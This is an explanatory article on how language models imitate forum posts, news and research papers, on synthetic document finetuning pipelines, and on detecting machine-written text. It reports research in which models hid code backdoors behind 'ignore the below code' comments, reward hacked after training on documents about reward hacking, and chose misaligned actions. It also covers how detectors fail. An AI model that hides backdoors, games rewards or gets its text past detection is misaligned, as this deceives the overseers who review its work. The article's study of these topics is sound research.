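# Genre and register mismatch in machine-written forum posts, news articles and research papers

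## Genre conventions, and why documents are fabricated for training

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a forum thread, a news story or a research paper on request. They usually get the layout right but tend to miss the habits of people who write in these genres, such as the typos and stray replies in a thread, the sourcing in a news report, and the dense citation and hedging in a paper. This hardly matters for a sample press release, but it matters more when the text has to pass for a real document, as with the millions that AI researchers now generate to train other models.

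### Genre and register

A genre is a recognised kind of document with its own purpose and conventions. Register is a narrower thing, the vocabulary and grammar typical of a situation of use, such as casual chat or academic prose. Suppose a city closes a bridge. Three made-up sentences show how the event might surface in a forum thread, a news report and a paper:

- "they shut harrow lane AGAIN?? does anyone know if the 14 still goes over"
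- "LEEDS, 4 March — The city council closed Harrow Lane bridge on Tuesday after inspectors found cracks in two supports, a spokeswoman said."
- "Cracking of this kind may reflect fatigue rather than overload (Ahmed and Ruiz, 2019), although the inspection covered only two of eleven supports."

The forum post belongs to its genre because it is a question to anyone reading, posted to get replies. Its register shows in the lower case, the doubled question mark and the unexplained reference to "the 14", a bus that locals would know. The news report opens with a dateline (the place and date of filing) and attributes its claim to a spokeswoman. The paper cites sources and hedges twice in one sentence.

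Genre and register can vary independently. A newspaper column may be chatty, and a specialist who answers a forum question may write three paragraphs of near-academic prose. An imitation can therefore get one right and the other wrong, or mix two genres. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reprints the opening of a machine-written document presented as "A News Feature on AI Safety Research". An abstract comes straight after the headline, although news features do not have abstracts. The text then continues in the style of a journal article, referring to "a controlled study" and unnamed "researchers" but giving no place or date.

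Anyone can state that fault as a rule and check it in a single text, and the same goes for a missing dateline or a paper whose citations have no entries in its reference list. Other conventions are habits, which show only in frequencies. No forum post has to contain a typo, most replies stay on topic, and some threads have posts of similar length. But a thousand threads in which nobody misspells a word, nobody answers the wrong person and every post runs to four sentences don't match how people write on forums, even though no single thread breaks a rule. Over-clean text departs from its genre in this way, because it lacks the usual errors, digressions and unevenness.

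Judging one text alone (document-level detection) is a different task from judging a whole collection (corpus-level detection), where small regularities add up. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that words expressing surprise appeared far more often in their synthetic documents than in ordinary web text. It is unremarkable for one article to call its news surprising, but the habit becomes noticeable when it recurs across a corpus.

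### What makes a document synthetic

Language models come in two main forms. A base model has learned only to continue text. Given the dateline above, it will write something like a news report, because that is what follows datelines in its training data. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to answer requests as an assistant would. This second stage uses much less data than the first. In the models that Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built for *Alignment Pretraining*, the base stage used about 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The assistant stage used 2.15 million conversations (about 4 billion tokens over two passes), then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

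A synthetic document is a text that a language model writes to resemble a document found in the world. Its implied author is a person in some real setting, such as a newsroom, a laboratory or a bus-users' forum, and its implied reader is someone other than the person who requested it. Ordinary assistant output, by contrast, is openly a reply from an assistant to the person who asked. Habits that are helpful in an assistant's reply can therefore be faults in a synthetic document. For example, an assistant drafting a letter for a user is right to leave "[Name here]" for the user to fill in, but the same placeholder in a letter that has supposedly been sent reveals that the letter is fabricated. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) report in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* that they found such placeholders in their first drafts of synthetic documents.

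*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) has a better example. Sutradhar and Roger wanted documents to support the false claim that in December 2026 the Juno spacecraft found that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had vanished. One result is a short piece entitled "Goodbye to the Great Red Spot". Its narrator keeps returning to the thought that Cassini sketched the storm in 1665, dates the discovery to a numbered pass of the spacecraft on 11 December, and remarks that textbooks now say "was", adding, "That still stings." The feeling is invented, but the piece does have a personal voice. It also places a real astronomer in its account of an invented discovery, which gives it anchoring details, meaning names, institutions, outlets, venues, places or dates that tie a document to the real world and that a reader can check.

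### Who makes them, and why

Some AI safety researchers fabricate documents for training. Wang and colleagues came from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, the research training programme MATS and the data company Scale AI. Their method, synthetic document finetuning (SDF), further trains a model on synthetic documents, as if they were pretraining data, to change what it believes or how it behaves. They use "believes" loosely to mean that the model behaves consistently with a fact across a wide range of contexts, and they leave open whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense.

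The beliefs in these experiments are often deliberately absurd, such as that bakers preheat the oven to 450°F and use frozen butter, or that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. False beliefs make a clean test because a model that now recommends 450°F is very unlikely to have learned that from real cookbooks. Other experiments have practical aims. Wang and colleagues gave a model false instructions for dangerous procedures, including making ricin, so that a user who got past its refusals would receive a useless recipe. They also trained a model to believe that human reviewers skip any code that follows a comment like "ignore the below code". When told to hide backdoors in its code, the model sometimes added such comments, which in principle would show an overseer where to look. The second demonstration is a toy example, and the team reports that writing the false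 fact into the model's instructions also worked.

Other researchers want models with known flaws so that they can study how a flaw arises or test whether auditors can find it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a model on texts that discuss Claude's supposed tendency to reward hack (to score well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task) but contain no demonstrations of it. The model then hacked more or less often depending on the texts' content, a result the team calls preliminary. According to *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), other safety projects have used SDF to teach a model exploits for reinforcement learning and to give it background knowledge about its own training. *Social Priors* (2026) sorts the targets of this literature into facts about the world, the model's own situation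 and the behavior of AI systems in general. It also adds a new target, what the model expects of its users.

By far the largest corpus here is about how AI systems in general behave. Pretraining data contain a lot of writing about machines that deceive their makers, from science fiction to technical papers, and Tice and colleagues asked whether that writing makes a model more likely to behave the same way. They started from 2,671 multiple-choice questions, in each of which an AI system must choose between an aligned action (roughly, the one its developers would want) and a tempting misaligned one. For each question, a few language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI chooses the aligned action and about as many in which it chooses the misaligned one. The resulting 14.9 million documents, about 11 billion tokens, were written as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts,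 textbook chapters, science fiction and film plot summaries, and they include the news feature with an abstract.

The team then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text that included about 1% documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the good examples and 51% for the one trained with the bad examples. On 1,503 further questions for which no documents had been generated, the good examples still cut the rate from 40% to 6%, while the bad ones made no difference. Part of the gain lasted through identical assistant training. With a prompt asking for helpful and harmless conduct, the rates were then 9% for the model with the good examples and 34% for the ordinary one.

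These results are still multiple-choice answers about scenarios much like those in the documents. OpenAI took 230,000 documents from each pile, about 340 million tokens, and inserted them later in the training of a model the size of its o4-mini. The same questions again showed a gap between the two piles, though a smaller one. On tests that used realistic conversations, or tasks where the model acts on its own, OpenAI found no consistent difference. The dose was far lower than in the original experiment, and OpenAI says it may have been too low, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. They are still a reason for caution about what the 9% means beyond multiple-choice questions.

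Simulated social networks also need fabricated posts, to fill a feed or to stand in for a population of users. These posts are part of an experiment's environment and aren't necessarily used for training. They should still read like real posts, because a feed in which everyone writes like an assistant is a poor model of a real one.

### The standard pipeline

Wang and colleagues built on two earlier safety projects to develop the procedure that later SDF work mostly follows. It begins with a universe context, a description of an (often fictional) state of affairs on which a set of synthetic documents is based. In the baking example, professionals recommend 450°F, frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. Slocum and colleagues write several paragraphs of context, partly to settle details that a bare claim leaves open. For example, the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube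 law doesn't specify whether the length of Earth's year changes. If the context doesn't specify this either, the answer can vary from one document to the next.

The researchers extract a list of key facts from the universe context. For each fact, a language model brainstorms types of online document that might naturally mention it, then turns each type into more specific ideas. For example, "trade magazine article" might become a profile of a hotel pastry chef who explains her oven settings to an apprentice. The model writes several full documents from each idea. Finally, a model lists the faults of each draft and rewrites it, once or several times.

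All this branching repeats one claim 40,000 times, but the resulting variety of genres is useful for more than disguise. Slocum and colleagues held the number of documents fixed and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them, down to a single prompt that only paraphrased the universe context. Variety made little difference when they asked the trained model about the fact directly, but it made a large difference when the fact was only indirectly relevant, as when the model had to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

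The genre is introduced at the brainstorming step, as a name on a list. Wang and colleagues don't describe giving the generating model a real trade magazine or forum thread at any step. Giving the model real documents to imitate is called exemplar conditioning, which is an addition to the standard recipe.

Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, for each fact. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web texts from the public C4 collection. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to predict the documents token by token, with no question or request around them. Every synthetic document began with the same short tag, which the model was not trained to predict. Without the tag and the web texts, the model was too prone to bring up the implanted fact in reply to unrelated questions. Generating the documents cost about $80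 per fact with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with the cheaper GPT-4.1 Nano. Smaller sets can be enough, since the model typically began to side with the false fact at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

Five hundred tokens, which is under a page and a half of print, is a plausible length for a short news item or a forum post, but a research paper of that size is only an abstract and a few paragraphs. It is somewhat short even for news, since Wang and colleagues collected real documents about recent events for comparison and found them twice as long on average as their synthetic ones. The method also allows longer documents. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which uses the process of Slocum and colleagues to present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, reports about 56,000 documents and 200 million tokens, or some 3,500 tokens per document. Mixing in web text is now common too; *Behavioral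 Couplings* (2026) combines it with documents about a behavioural profile that the model should take on.

Sutradhar and Roger used the same recipe, with newer models, for their piece on the Red Spot. For each fact, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a universe context of five to eight paragraphs, six to ten key facts and a list of eighteen document types, and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the documents. Ordinary SDF needs a new training run for every set of facts, but Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that accepts whatever fact an operator puts in a marked field of the prompt. They therefore trained on documents about many facts, with each document preceded by its own fact. The main run used nearly half a million documents on 1,025 facts. In a separate series of runs, they varied the number of facts and asked simple questions about false facts that were not in the training data. The original model acted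 on the fact without citing the prompt as its source in 9% of answers, compared with 86% after training on ten thousand facts. The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which inflates the figure, and the model abandoned facts under pushback more readily than one trained with ordinary SDF.

Their instructions also treat register as a setting separate from genre. Sonnet 5 receives each document type in combination with one of six registers (formal, journalistic, casual, technical, enthusiast, instructional), one of three lengths between 110 and 520 words, and one of four ways of introducing the fact, from plain statement to passing mention. That makes 1,296 possible combinations for about 500 documents per fact. This adds variety, but some combinations, such as a casual textbook passage of 110 words, are rare in real writing. A final edit then removes placeholders,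 commentary about the writing task, and all hedging. A recipe can do without hedges, but they are one of the conventions that mark a research paper.

Pipelines like these leave open which conventions a model fails to follow when it writes a thread, a news report or a paper to order, and whether a human reader, a classifier or the model trained on the result can detect the failures.

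## Measuring how far an imitation is from its genre

An editor would notice an abstract in a news feature at once, but you have to count to show that a model uses too few contractions or that the posts in its threads are too similar. Researchers measure such departures in four main ways: they count grammatical features, calculate a distance between a collection of imitations and a collection of genuine texts, train a classifier to tell the two collections apart, or ask people to judge the texts. An imitation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

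### Counting grammatical features

The linguist Douglas Biber published the best-known list of features in 1988. Its 67 entries include past-tense verbs, first-person pronouns, passives, average word length and "downtoners" such as *barely* and *nearly*. A program tags each word with its part of speech and counts the features. Longer texts contain more of nearly every feature, so *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) and similar studies convert the counts to rates per 1,000 tokens.

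Biber applied the list to 23 registers and found that some features rise and fall together. Texts with many contractions, for instance, also tend to have many questions and few long words. He reduced the 67 features to six dimensions, and a text's score on each is a weighted sum of its feature rates.

| Dimension | High scores | Low scores | Some features that raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational | Contractions, present tense, *I* and *you*, verbs of thinking |
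| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative | Past tense, third-person pronouns, verbs of saying |
| 3 | Explicit reference | Reference that depends on the situation | Relative clauses with *who* and *which*, nominalizations (nouns such as *closure*) |
| 4 | Overtly persuasive | Neutral | Infinitives, *will*, *must*, *if* clauses |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract | Passives, linking words such as *therefore* |
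| 6 | Elaborated on the spot | Integrated | *That* clauses after verbs, demonstratives |

The labels follow *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), except for the third dimension, where the paper lists the poles in an order that does not fit Biber's weights. The dimensions depend on the language and the corpus. For Czech, the benchmark uses a model with 137 features and eight dimensions.

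In the bridge example, the forum post contains *does*, *know* and *anyone*, which all raise the first score, while the news sentence has many nouns, which lower it. Neither is long enough to score reliably. One contraction in a 20-word post is a rate of 50 per 1,000 words, but it is almost no evidence of the writer's habits. *Neurobiber* (2025) describes a counting program that accepts very short social media posts but usually processes text in chunks of 1,000 tokens.

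The 67 features do not include typos, datelines, reference lists or replies to the wrong person. The counts therefore measure register, and they reveal a genre error only if it changes the grammar. A news report, for example, scores almost exactly the same with or without a dateline.

### A distance between whole collections

Two collections of texts can differ even when their average rates match. Suppose half of a forum's posts are 2 words long and half are 200, while every imitation is 101. Both collections average 101 words per text, although no real post is close to that length. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) detects such differences because it compares the full distributions of the texts.

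Each text becomes a point with 67 coordinates, one per feature. A function called a kernel converts the distance between two points into a similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and approaches 0 for very different ones:

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth *h* sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If *x* and *x′* are human texts and *y* and *y′* are machine texts, all drawn at random, then

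$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The squared distance is the average similarity of two human texts, plus the average similarity of two machine texts, minus twice the average similarity of a human text and a machine text. For example, if these averages were 0.60, 0.70 and 0.55, the squared distance would be 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.20. With this kernel, the distance is zero only if the human and machine texts have identical distributions of features.

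*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives an equivalent definition of MMD as the largest difference in average score between the two collections that any scoring function of limited size in a certain family can produce. The function that produces this difference is, up to a scaling factor, the witness function. Its value for a text is the text's average similarity to one collection minus its average similarity to the other.

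The witness function is useful because MMD alone is a single number that doesn't show which texts or habits produce it. Squared MMD also shrinks quickly when real and fabricated texts are mixed. If a tenth of a collection is imitation, its squared MMD from an all-real collection is only a hundredth of what it would be for pure imitation. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) shows that the witness function shrinks only to a tenth.

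### Seven models in five registers

In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) combine Biber's features with MMD to measure each register separately. They collected human texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so that the sample would contain little or no machine writing. They then built a prompt from the information attached to each text and had seven models each write a counterpart.

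| Register | Human texts | What the prompt supplied | Closest to people | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken conversation | Transcripts from the Spoken British National Corpus 2014 | Speakers' ages, jobs and relationship; place; topics | Qwen | 98.8% |
| Research papers | Introductions of papers from ACL, a computational linguistics conference, 2009–2018 | Title and abstract | Apertus 70B | 95.1% |
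| How-to guides | wikiHow articles | Title and headline | Apertus 70B | 92.0% |
| Stories | Posts from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | Another user's story idea | Qwen | 92.3% |
| News | BBC articles from the XSum dataset | One-sentence summary | Qwen | 95.4% |

The models were Apertus 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 32B and 8B, and Gemma 3 27B and 12B, where B stands for billion parameters. All are open models from 2024 and 2025, and all are instruction-tuned, because base models tend not to follow such prompts. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart and Markey, 2024) reports that base models use these features at rates closer to people's, so the choice of instruction-tuned models affects the result.

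Earlier studies often gave a model the start of a human text to continue, which already contains the patterns being studied. Nieth and colleagues instead described the situation and left the model to infer the register. For news, for example, they told the model it was a writer for a British newspaper and asked for at least 400 words based on a summary. They gave it no examples in the basic setting. In three other settings, they gave it one, two or three human texts from the same register on other subjects.

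The team cut every text, human or machine, to about 400 tokens, the shortest length at which the features are stable, and compared samples of 600 texts. As a baseline, they also measured the distance between pairs of samples from the human corpus. Their version of the formula includes each text's similarity to itself, so even the distance between two human samples is slightly above zero. In every register, the upper end of the 95% range for these human-to-human distances was about 0.0025.

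Every model exceeded that limit in every register, with or without examples, and by so much that the human range is too narrow to see on a chart of the models' distances. Conversation was the hardest register relative to the human limit, with distances many times larger than it and well above those for how-to guides. Raw distances are strictly comparable only within a register, because the standardisation and bandwidth differ between registers.

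The Qwen models were closest to human text in conversation, stories and news, although both are much smaller than the 70B models. Apertus was closest in papers and how-to guides. Models in the same family resembled one another even at different sizes, while the Gemma models were unlike the rest. Qwen was trained partly on the output of larger models and Apertus was not, so training on synthetic text does not by itself seem to make a model's register less human.

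Human examples in the prompt usually reduced the distance slightly. The exception was Llama 8B, whose distance dropped sharply in stories and news. In conversation, though, it did better with one example than with two or three.

The team also tried four other wordings of the conversation prompt, which changed the distances but not the order of the models. In the standard prompts, every answer began with "Certainly, here is my answer:", which is how an assistant opens a reply. This may have put the models at a disadvantage. At least one of the alternative prompts kept a similar opening, so this check doesn't settle how much the phrase matters.

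The feature counts help explain the distances. All the models used longer words than people in every register. With a few exceptions in stories, they also used more adjectives before nouns, more nominalizations and more participle clauses (as in "bouncing off the glass walls"), and fewer past-tense verbs. Other differences were specific to one register. In conversation every model overused constructions like "the person to whom", in papers they split more infinitives, and in news they more often made a *that* clause the subject of a sentence.

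On Biber's dimensions, the machine conversations were less involved than real ones, and all the models except Apertus wrote papers that were more narrative than the human papers. People were more persuasive than the models in how-to guides and stories.

One story prompt asked how a Jeep had again ended up in a rooftop office. The human writer's story began with a roommate's leftover pizza and stayed on it until an officer asked what the pizza had to do with anything. Gemma 12B repeated the question and described the scene, using ten adjectives before nouns to the human's two. The counts measure that difference but miss what is arguably the bigger one, that the human writer spent the opening on a digression and made a joke of it.

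Nieth and colleagues also measured how much the texts varied within each collection, by adding up the variances of the 67 features. In how-to guides, stories and news, all the models varied less than people. They tended to vary less in papers too, although Apertus and Llama 8B were within the human range. In conversation, where the models were furthest from people, they varied more than people did. So more variety is an improvement only if it is the kind found in the register.

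The framework removes much of what makes a document look real. Preparing the online texts involved replacing line breaks and indentation with single spaces and excluding stories with unusually heavy punctuation. The framework also doesn't measure whether a text is accurate or tells a good story. The results may not hold for newer and larger models, such as the Claude models that wrote Sutradhar and Roger's documents.

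### Classifiers and the best possible detector

The last column of the table comes from a third measure, a classifier. For each register, Nieth and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on equal numbers of human and machine texts, using only the 67 features, and tested it on the fifth of the texts they had held back. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the results and applies a cut-off. Even these simple classifiers were right at least 92% of the time. A single classifier for all five registers was right 88% of the time, which suggests that the clues differ between registers.

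How well any classifier can do depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, start from a standard result: for any detector, the false-positive rate (the share of human texts it flags) plus the share of machine texts it misses is at least 1 − TV. If half the texts are human and half are machine-written, the error rate is half of that sum. The best possible detector therefore has

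$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

*Mimic and Classify* (2018) states the same rule as an error of 1/2 − TV/2. A likelihood-ratio test reaches this limit by labeling a text "machine" if the machine is more likely than a person to have produced exactly that text, and "human" otherwise.

Nobody can run that test on real documents, because nobody knows the probability that a person would write a given post. A real classifier therefore gives only a lower bound on the distance, as *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) explains. The 95.4% accuracy for news means that the total variation distance is at least about 0.91, leaving sampling error aside. But a classifier that is right only half the time doesn't prove that the imitation is perfect, because the classifier may be weak, or its input may lack the features that distinguish the imitation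 from real writing.

### One clean post, twenty clean posts

A single post without typos is weak evidence of imitation. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of real forum posts contain a typo but only 2% of imitations do. Then 60% of real posts and 98% of imitations have no typos, so an imitation is only about 1.6 times as likely as a real post to have none (0.98/0.60). If 1 post in 100 is an imitation, a post without typos is still more than 98% likely to be real.

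One clean post is only weak evidence of imitation, but the evidence accumulates across twenty independent posts that are either all real or all imitations. If all twenty are clean, their likelihood ratios multiply to 1.633 to the power of 20, which favours "imitation" by about 18,000 to 1. Even if only 1 such batch in 100 is fabricated, the odds are more than 180 to 1 that this one is.

The total variation distance for this feature is 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38, so the best detector that looks only for typos is right 69% of the time on single posts. For batches of twenty posts, the best rule is to answer "imitation" when two or fewer contain a typo, which is right about 99.5% of the time.

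Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, unless the human and machine distributions are identical, the total variation distance between collections of texts approaches 1 as the number of independent samples grows, and the remaining gap shrinks exponentially. If the distance between single texts is 0.1, the best detector is right 55% of the time on one text. But someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect many of its posts. In their bound, halving the distance between single texts quadruples the number of samples required.

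A fault that never occurs in real documents is quicker to find than one that sometimes does. If 1% of imitations (an invented figure) contain an unfilled placeholder such as "[Name here]", a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

The result depends heavily on the posts being independent, and posts by one person are not. Suppose 40% of posts contain typos because 40% of people make one in every post and the other 60% never do. A real account then has a 60% chance of producing twenty clean posts, and an imitation has a 67% chance, so the evidence for "imitation" falls from 18,000:1 to about 1.1:1. Collecting the twenty posts from different accounts avoids this problem, provided that one model is suspected of writing them all.

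A synthetic text can look genuine on its own even when the corpus it belongs to is detectably artificial. Corpus-level detection is the more relevant test for synthetic documents, because a model trained on 40,000 of them is exposed to patterns that recur across the whole collection. Revising the documents one at a time until each looks plausible may leave those patterns in place.

### Human judges

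Readers can notice things that a list of features misses, but experience makes a big difference. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to judge non-fiction articles. The real articles came from eight American publications, and a model wrote the imitations from only the title, subtitle, length and publication. Four of the judges never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. In the first experiment, these four labelled 57% of the machine articles as machine-written, but also 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. They still rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5.

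The other five judges frequently used language models for writing. They caught 93% of the imitations and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human articles. Across five experiments with models from 2024, their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles.

People make more grammatical errors than the models, but the inexperienced judges took correct grammar as a sign of a human author, so text with unusually few errors was more likely to fool them. The experienced judges looked for overused words and formulaic structure, and noticed that reporters repeat *says* where a model switches to *notes* or *explains*.

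Individual experts were much less reliable than the panel. One caught every article by Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro, and none when the prompt told o1-pro how to sound more human. This expert had relied too heavily on informality as a sign of a human writer. Another looked mainly for typical AI vocabulary and did worse with Claude because the words Claude tends to use were unfamiliar. A language model working from the experts' notes caught only 3% of the humanised o1-pro articles.

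These judges decided whether a human or a machine wrote each text, not whether it belonged to its genre. A press release written by a person would pass this test and still be a poor news report. The judges also read articles one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would notice a word that appears too often across a corpus. At the fee of $2 per text, five judges would cost $400,000 for one of Slocum and colleagues' sets of 40,000 documents, which cost $80 to generate, so in practice a team would have to judge a sample.

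### Confounds and hidden false positives

A high detection score may have little to do with genre. If the human posts are about cycling and the imitations are about gardening, a classifier can separate them by topic. It can also use length, and word counts alone could partly separate Wang and colleagues' synthetic documents from the longer real ones. One of Biber's features, the ratio of different words to total words, also depends on length, because it falls as a text grows and repeats more words. Nieth and colleagues limited both problems by building each prompt from the details of one human text and cutting all the texts to about the same length.

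Short texts are harder to judge. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) reports that every detector tested became less accurate as researchers shortened student essays in steps from about 300 words to 50. Many forum posts are shorter than 50 words.

Classifiers also tend to learn the habits of one generator. In the comparison by Russell and colleagues, a detector called RADAR flagged 67% of the articles by GPT-4o and none of those by Claude. A possible explanation, from *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), is that the features that best separate the texts in a detector's training data are also the ones most likely to change with a new domain, format or length. So when researchers edit synthetic documents until a classifier stops flagging them, they remove the clues that classifier used, but another classifier may still flag the documents using different clues.

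A detector with a high average score can still produce many false positives. Suppose a detector is right about 95% of human texts and 95% of machine texts, and it checks 10,000 documents, of which 100 are fabricated (the figures are again invented). It catches 95 of the fabricated documents but also flags 495 real ones, so about five out of six alarms are false. A useful report therefore states how many imitations a detector catches at a fixed, low false-positive rate, not just its overall accuracy.

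Detectors also misjudge some writers more often than others. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) recounts a 2023 test in which one detector flagged nearly 98% of English-test essays by Chinese students as machine-written, while detectors rarely misjudged native speakers. If such essays made up 2% of a test set, they would add only about two percentage points to the overall false-positive rate. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that trained detectors, like those that simply measure how predictable a text's words are, respond largely to how typical the text is, which would make a person's plain, predictable prose look machine-written.

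*BAID* (2025) breaks down detectors' errors by the topic and formality of the text and by the writer's age, education and dialect, among other things. Of these, formality matters most for comparing genres. A detector that treats formal prose as a sign of machine writing will flag real research papers and miss chatty imitations of forum posts, but its average score across both genres can still look good.

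## Why language models write too cleanly

Base models learn from huge numbers of real forum posts, typos included, so a lack of examples can't explain over-clean text. Something between the training data and the finished document removes the mess. It could be instruction tuning, raters' preference for familiar wording, the rule that picks each token, prompts with too little detail, or the use of one model for every voice. Researchers have tested instruction tuning by comparing models with and without it, and have tested parts of the explanations involving raters, token choice and the use of one model. The explanation involving prompts is plausible but appears to lack a direct test.

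### Instruction tuning

Reinhart and Markey began with 12,000 English texts of six kinds: academic articles, news, fiction, podcast transcripts, blogs, and film and television scripts. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each text. They gave the first passage to six models, had each write the next 500 words, and compared the results with the human author's continuation. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3, each both as a base model and after instruction tuning. Some models refused or gave unusable answers, which left 8,290 texts with a usable continuation from all six.

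The tuned models used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate. GPT-4o, the most extreme at 5.3 times, wrote "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows", which has two. The tuned models used nominalizations 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did. GPT-4o used passives with no named agent about half as often as people did. The Llama base models were much closer to the human rates on these features, and the 70B models generally showed the same patterns as the 8B ones.

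Vocabulary changed in the same way. GPT-4o used *camaraderie* 162 times as often as people did and *tapestry* 155 times as often, while the tuned models used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often. Such words may be unremarkable in a novel, but the models also used them in genres where readers don't expect them. A regression on Biber's grammatical features typically distinguished a tuned model's text from human text with over 90% accuracy, but was only about 75% accurate for the base models.

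The base and tuned models got slightly different tasks. Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, quotes the tuned models' instruction to continue "in the same style, tone, and diction". The base models received only the passage, so part of the gap may come from the instruction. Reinhart and Markey could not tell which part of the tuning changes the style, because the companies don't document it in detail. Base models also have faults, such as repetition, and one text by the 8B base model repeated the name Deborah 308 times.

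*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* describes a similar continuation test with 16 models, in English and Czech. The English texts come from BE21, a corpus of contemporary British writing in many genres. A human author's style also drifts between the two halves of a text, so the benchmark divides a model's average shift on each of Biber's dimensions by the standard error of that human drift. It then combines these scaled shifts into a single distance.

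The base version of Llama 3.1 405B had the best English score, with a shift about as large as the one between two halves of a human text. When continuing a memoirist's reflection on how she used to say "hope so", Llama keeps her plain, slightly self-critical voice, whereas GPT-4.5 describes hope as "brave, grounding, life-giving". An older base model, OpenAI's davinci-002, also did well, particularly on the dimension for explicit reference, where most other models moved far from the human texts. But it also predates the practice of training on other models' output, so its advantage may come partly from its data.

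The benchmark also compares two modes of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one that continues text and one that chats. The style of fiction changed most in chat mode, while press and academic texts changed little. The comparison is only indirect evidence about tuning, because the continuation mode had also been trained on human feedback.

The researchers couldn't make this comparison in Czech because they found no base model that worked properly. Neither version of Llama produced usable text. Claude 3 Opus had the best Czech score, a distance of about 40, and the worst English scores were only slightly higher. So the advice to use a base model may not help much with a language that has little training data.

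In *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing*, Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern without giving the models any human text to continue. They analysed 467,985 texts in eight genres, written by people and by eleven older models. The models were prompted with little more than a title. Nominalizations were again among the most overused features, especially in the chat models. Within a genre, the human texts often grouped with those of the base models. Contractions were also among the five most overused features, so the shift is not simply towards formality.

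Models do adapt to genre, though they keep some habits across all genres. In the same data, genre explained more of the variation in style than the choice of writer did, so a machine-written news story was more like a human news story than like a recipe by the same model.

Some of these habits may come from particular documents in the tuning data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story pattern with a lighthouse and the name Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Their work identifies the source of the habit, which a comparison of models before and after tuning does not.

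### Raters who prefer familiar wording

Instruction tuning usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate sample answers. In preference optimisation, they adjust it to produce the kind of answer raters prefer. Most of the loss of variety seems to happen in this second stage. In an experiment by Liu, also reported in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and a preference method called DPO reduced it. After alignment, a model's repeated answers all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in a standard test. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset.

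Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that preferences narrow the output because raters tend to favour familiar text, which the paper calls typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have encountered before and judge statements to be truer when they are easy to read. If this bias affects the ratings, a model trained on them will learn to favour familiar text too.

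The argument can be put in a formula. Let *x* be the prompt, *y* an answer, and π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*) the probability that the base model gives that answer, which stands in for how typical it is. *Verbalized Sampling* models the rater's reward as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

Here *r*<sub>true</sub> is the real usefulness of the answer, ε is noise, and α is the weight of typicality. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

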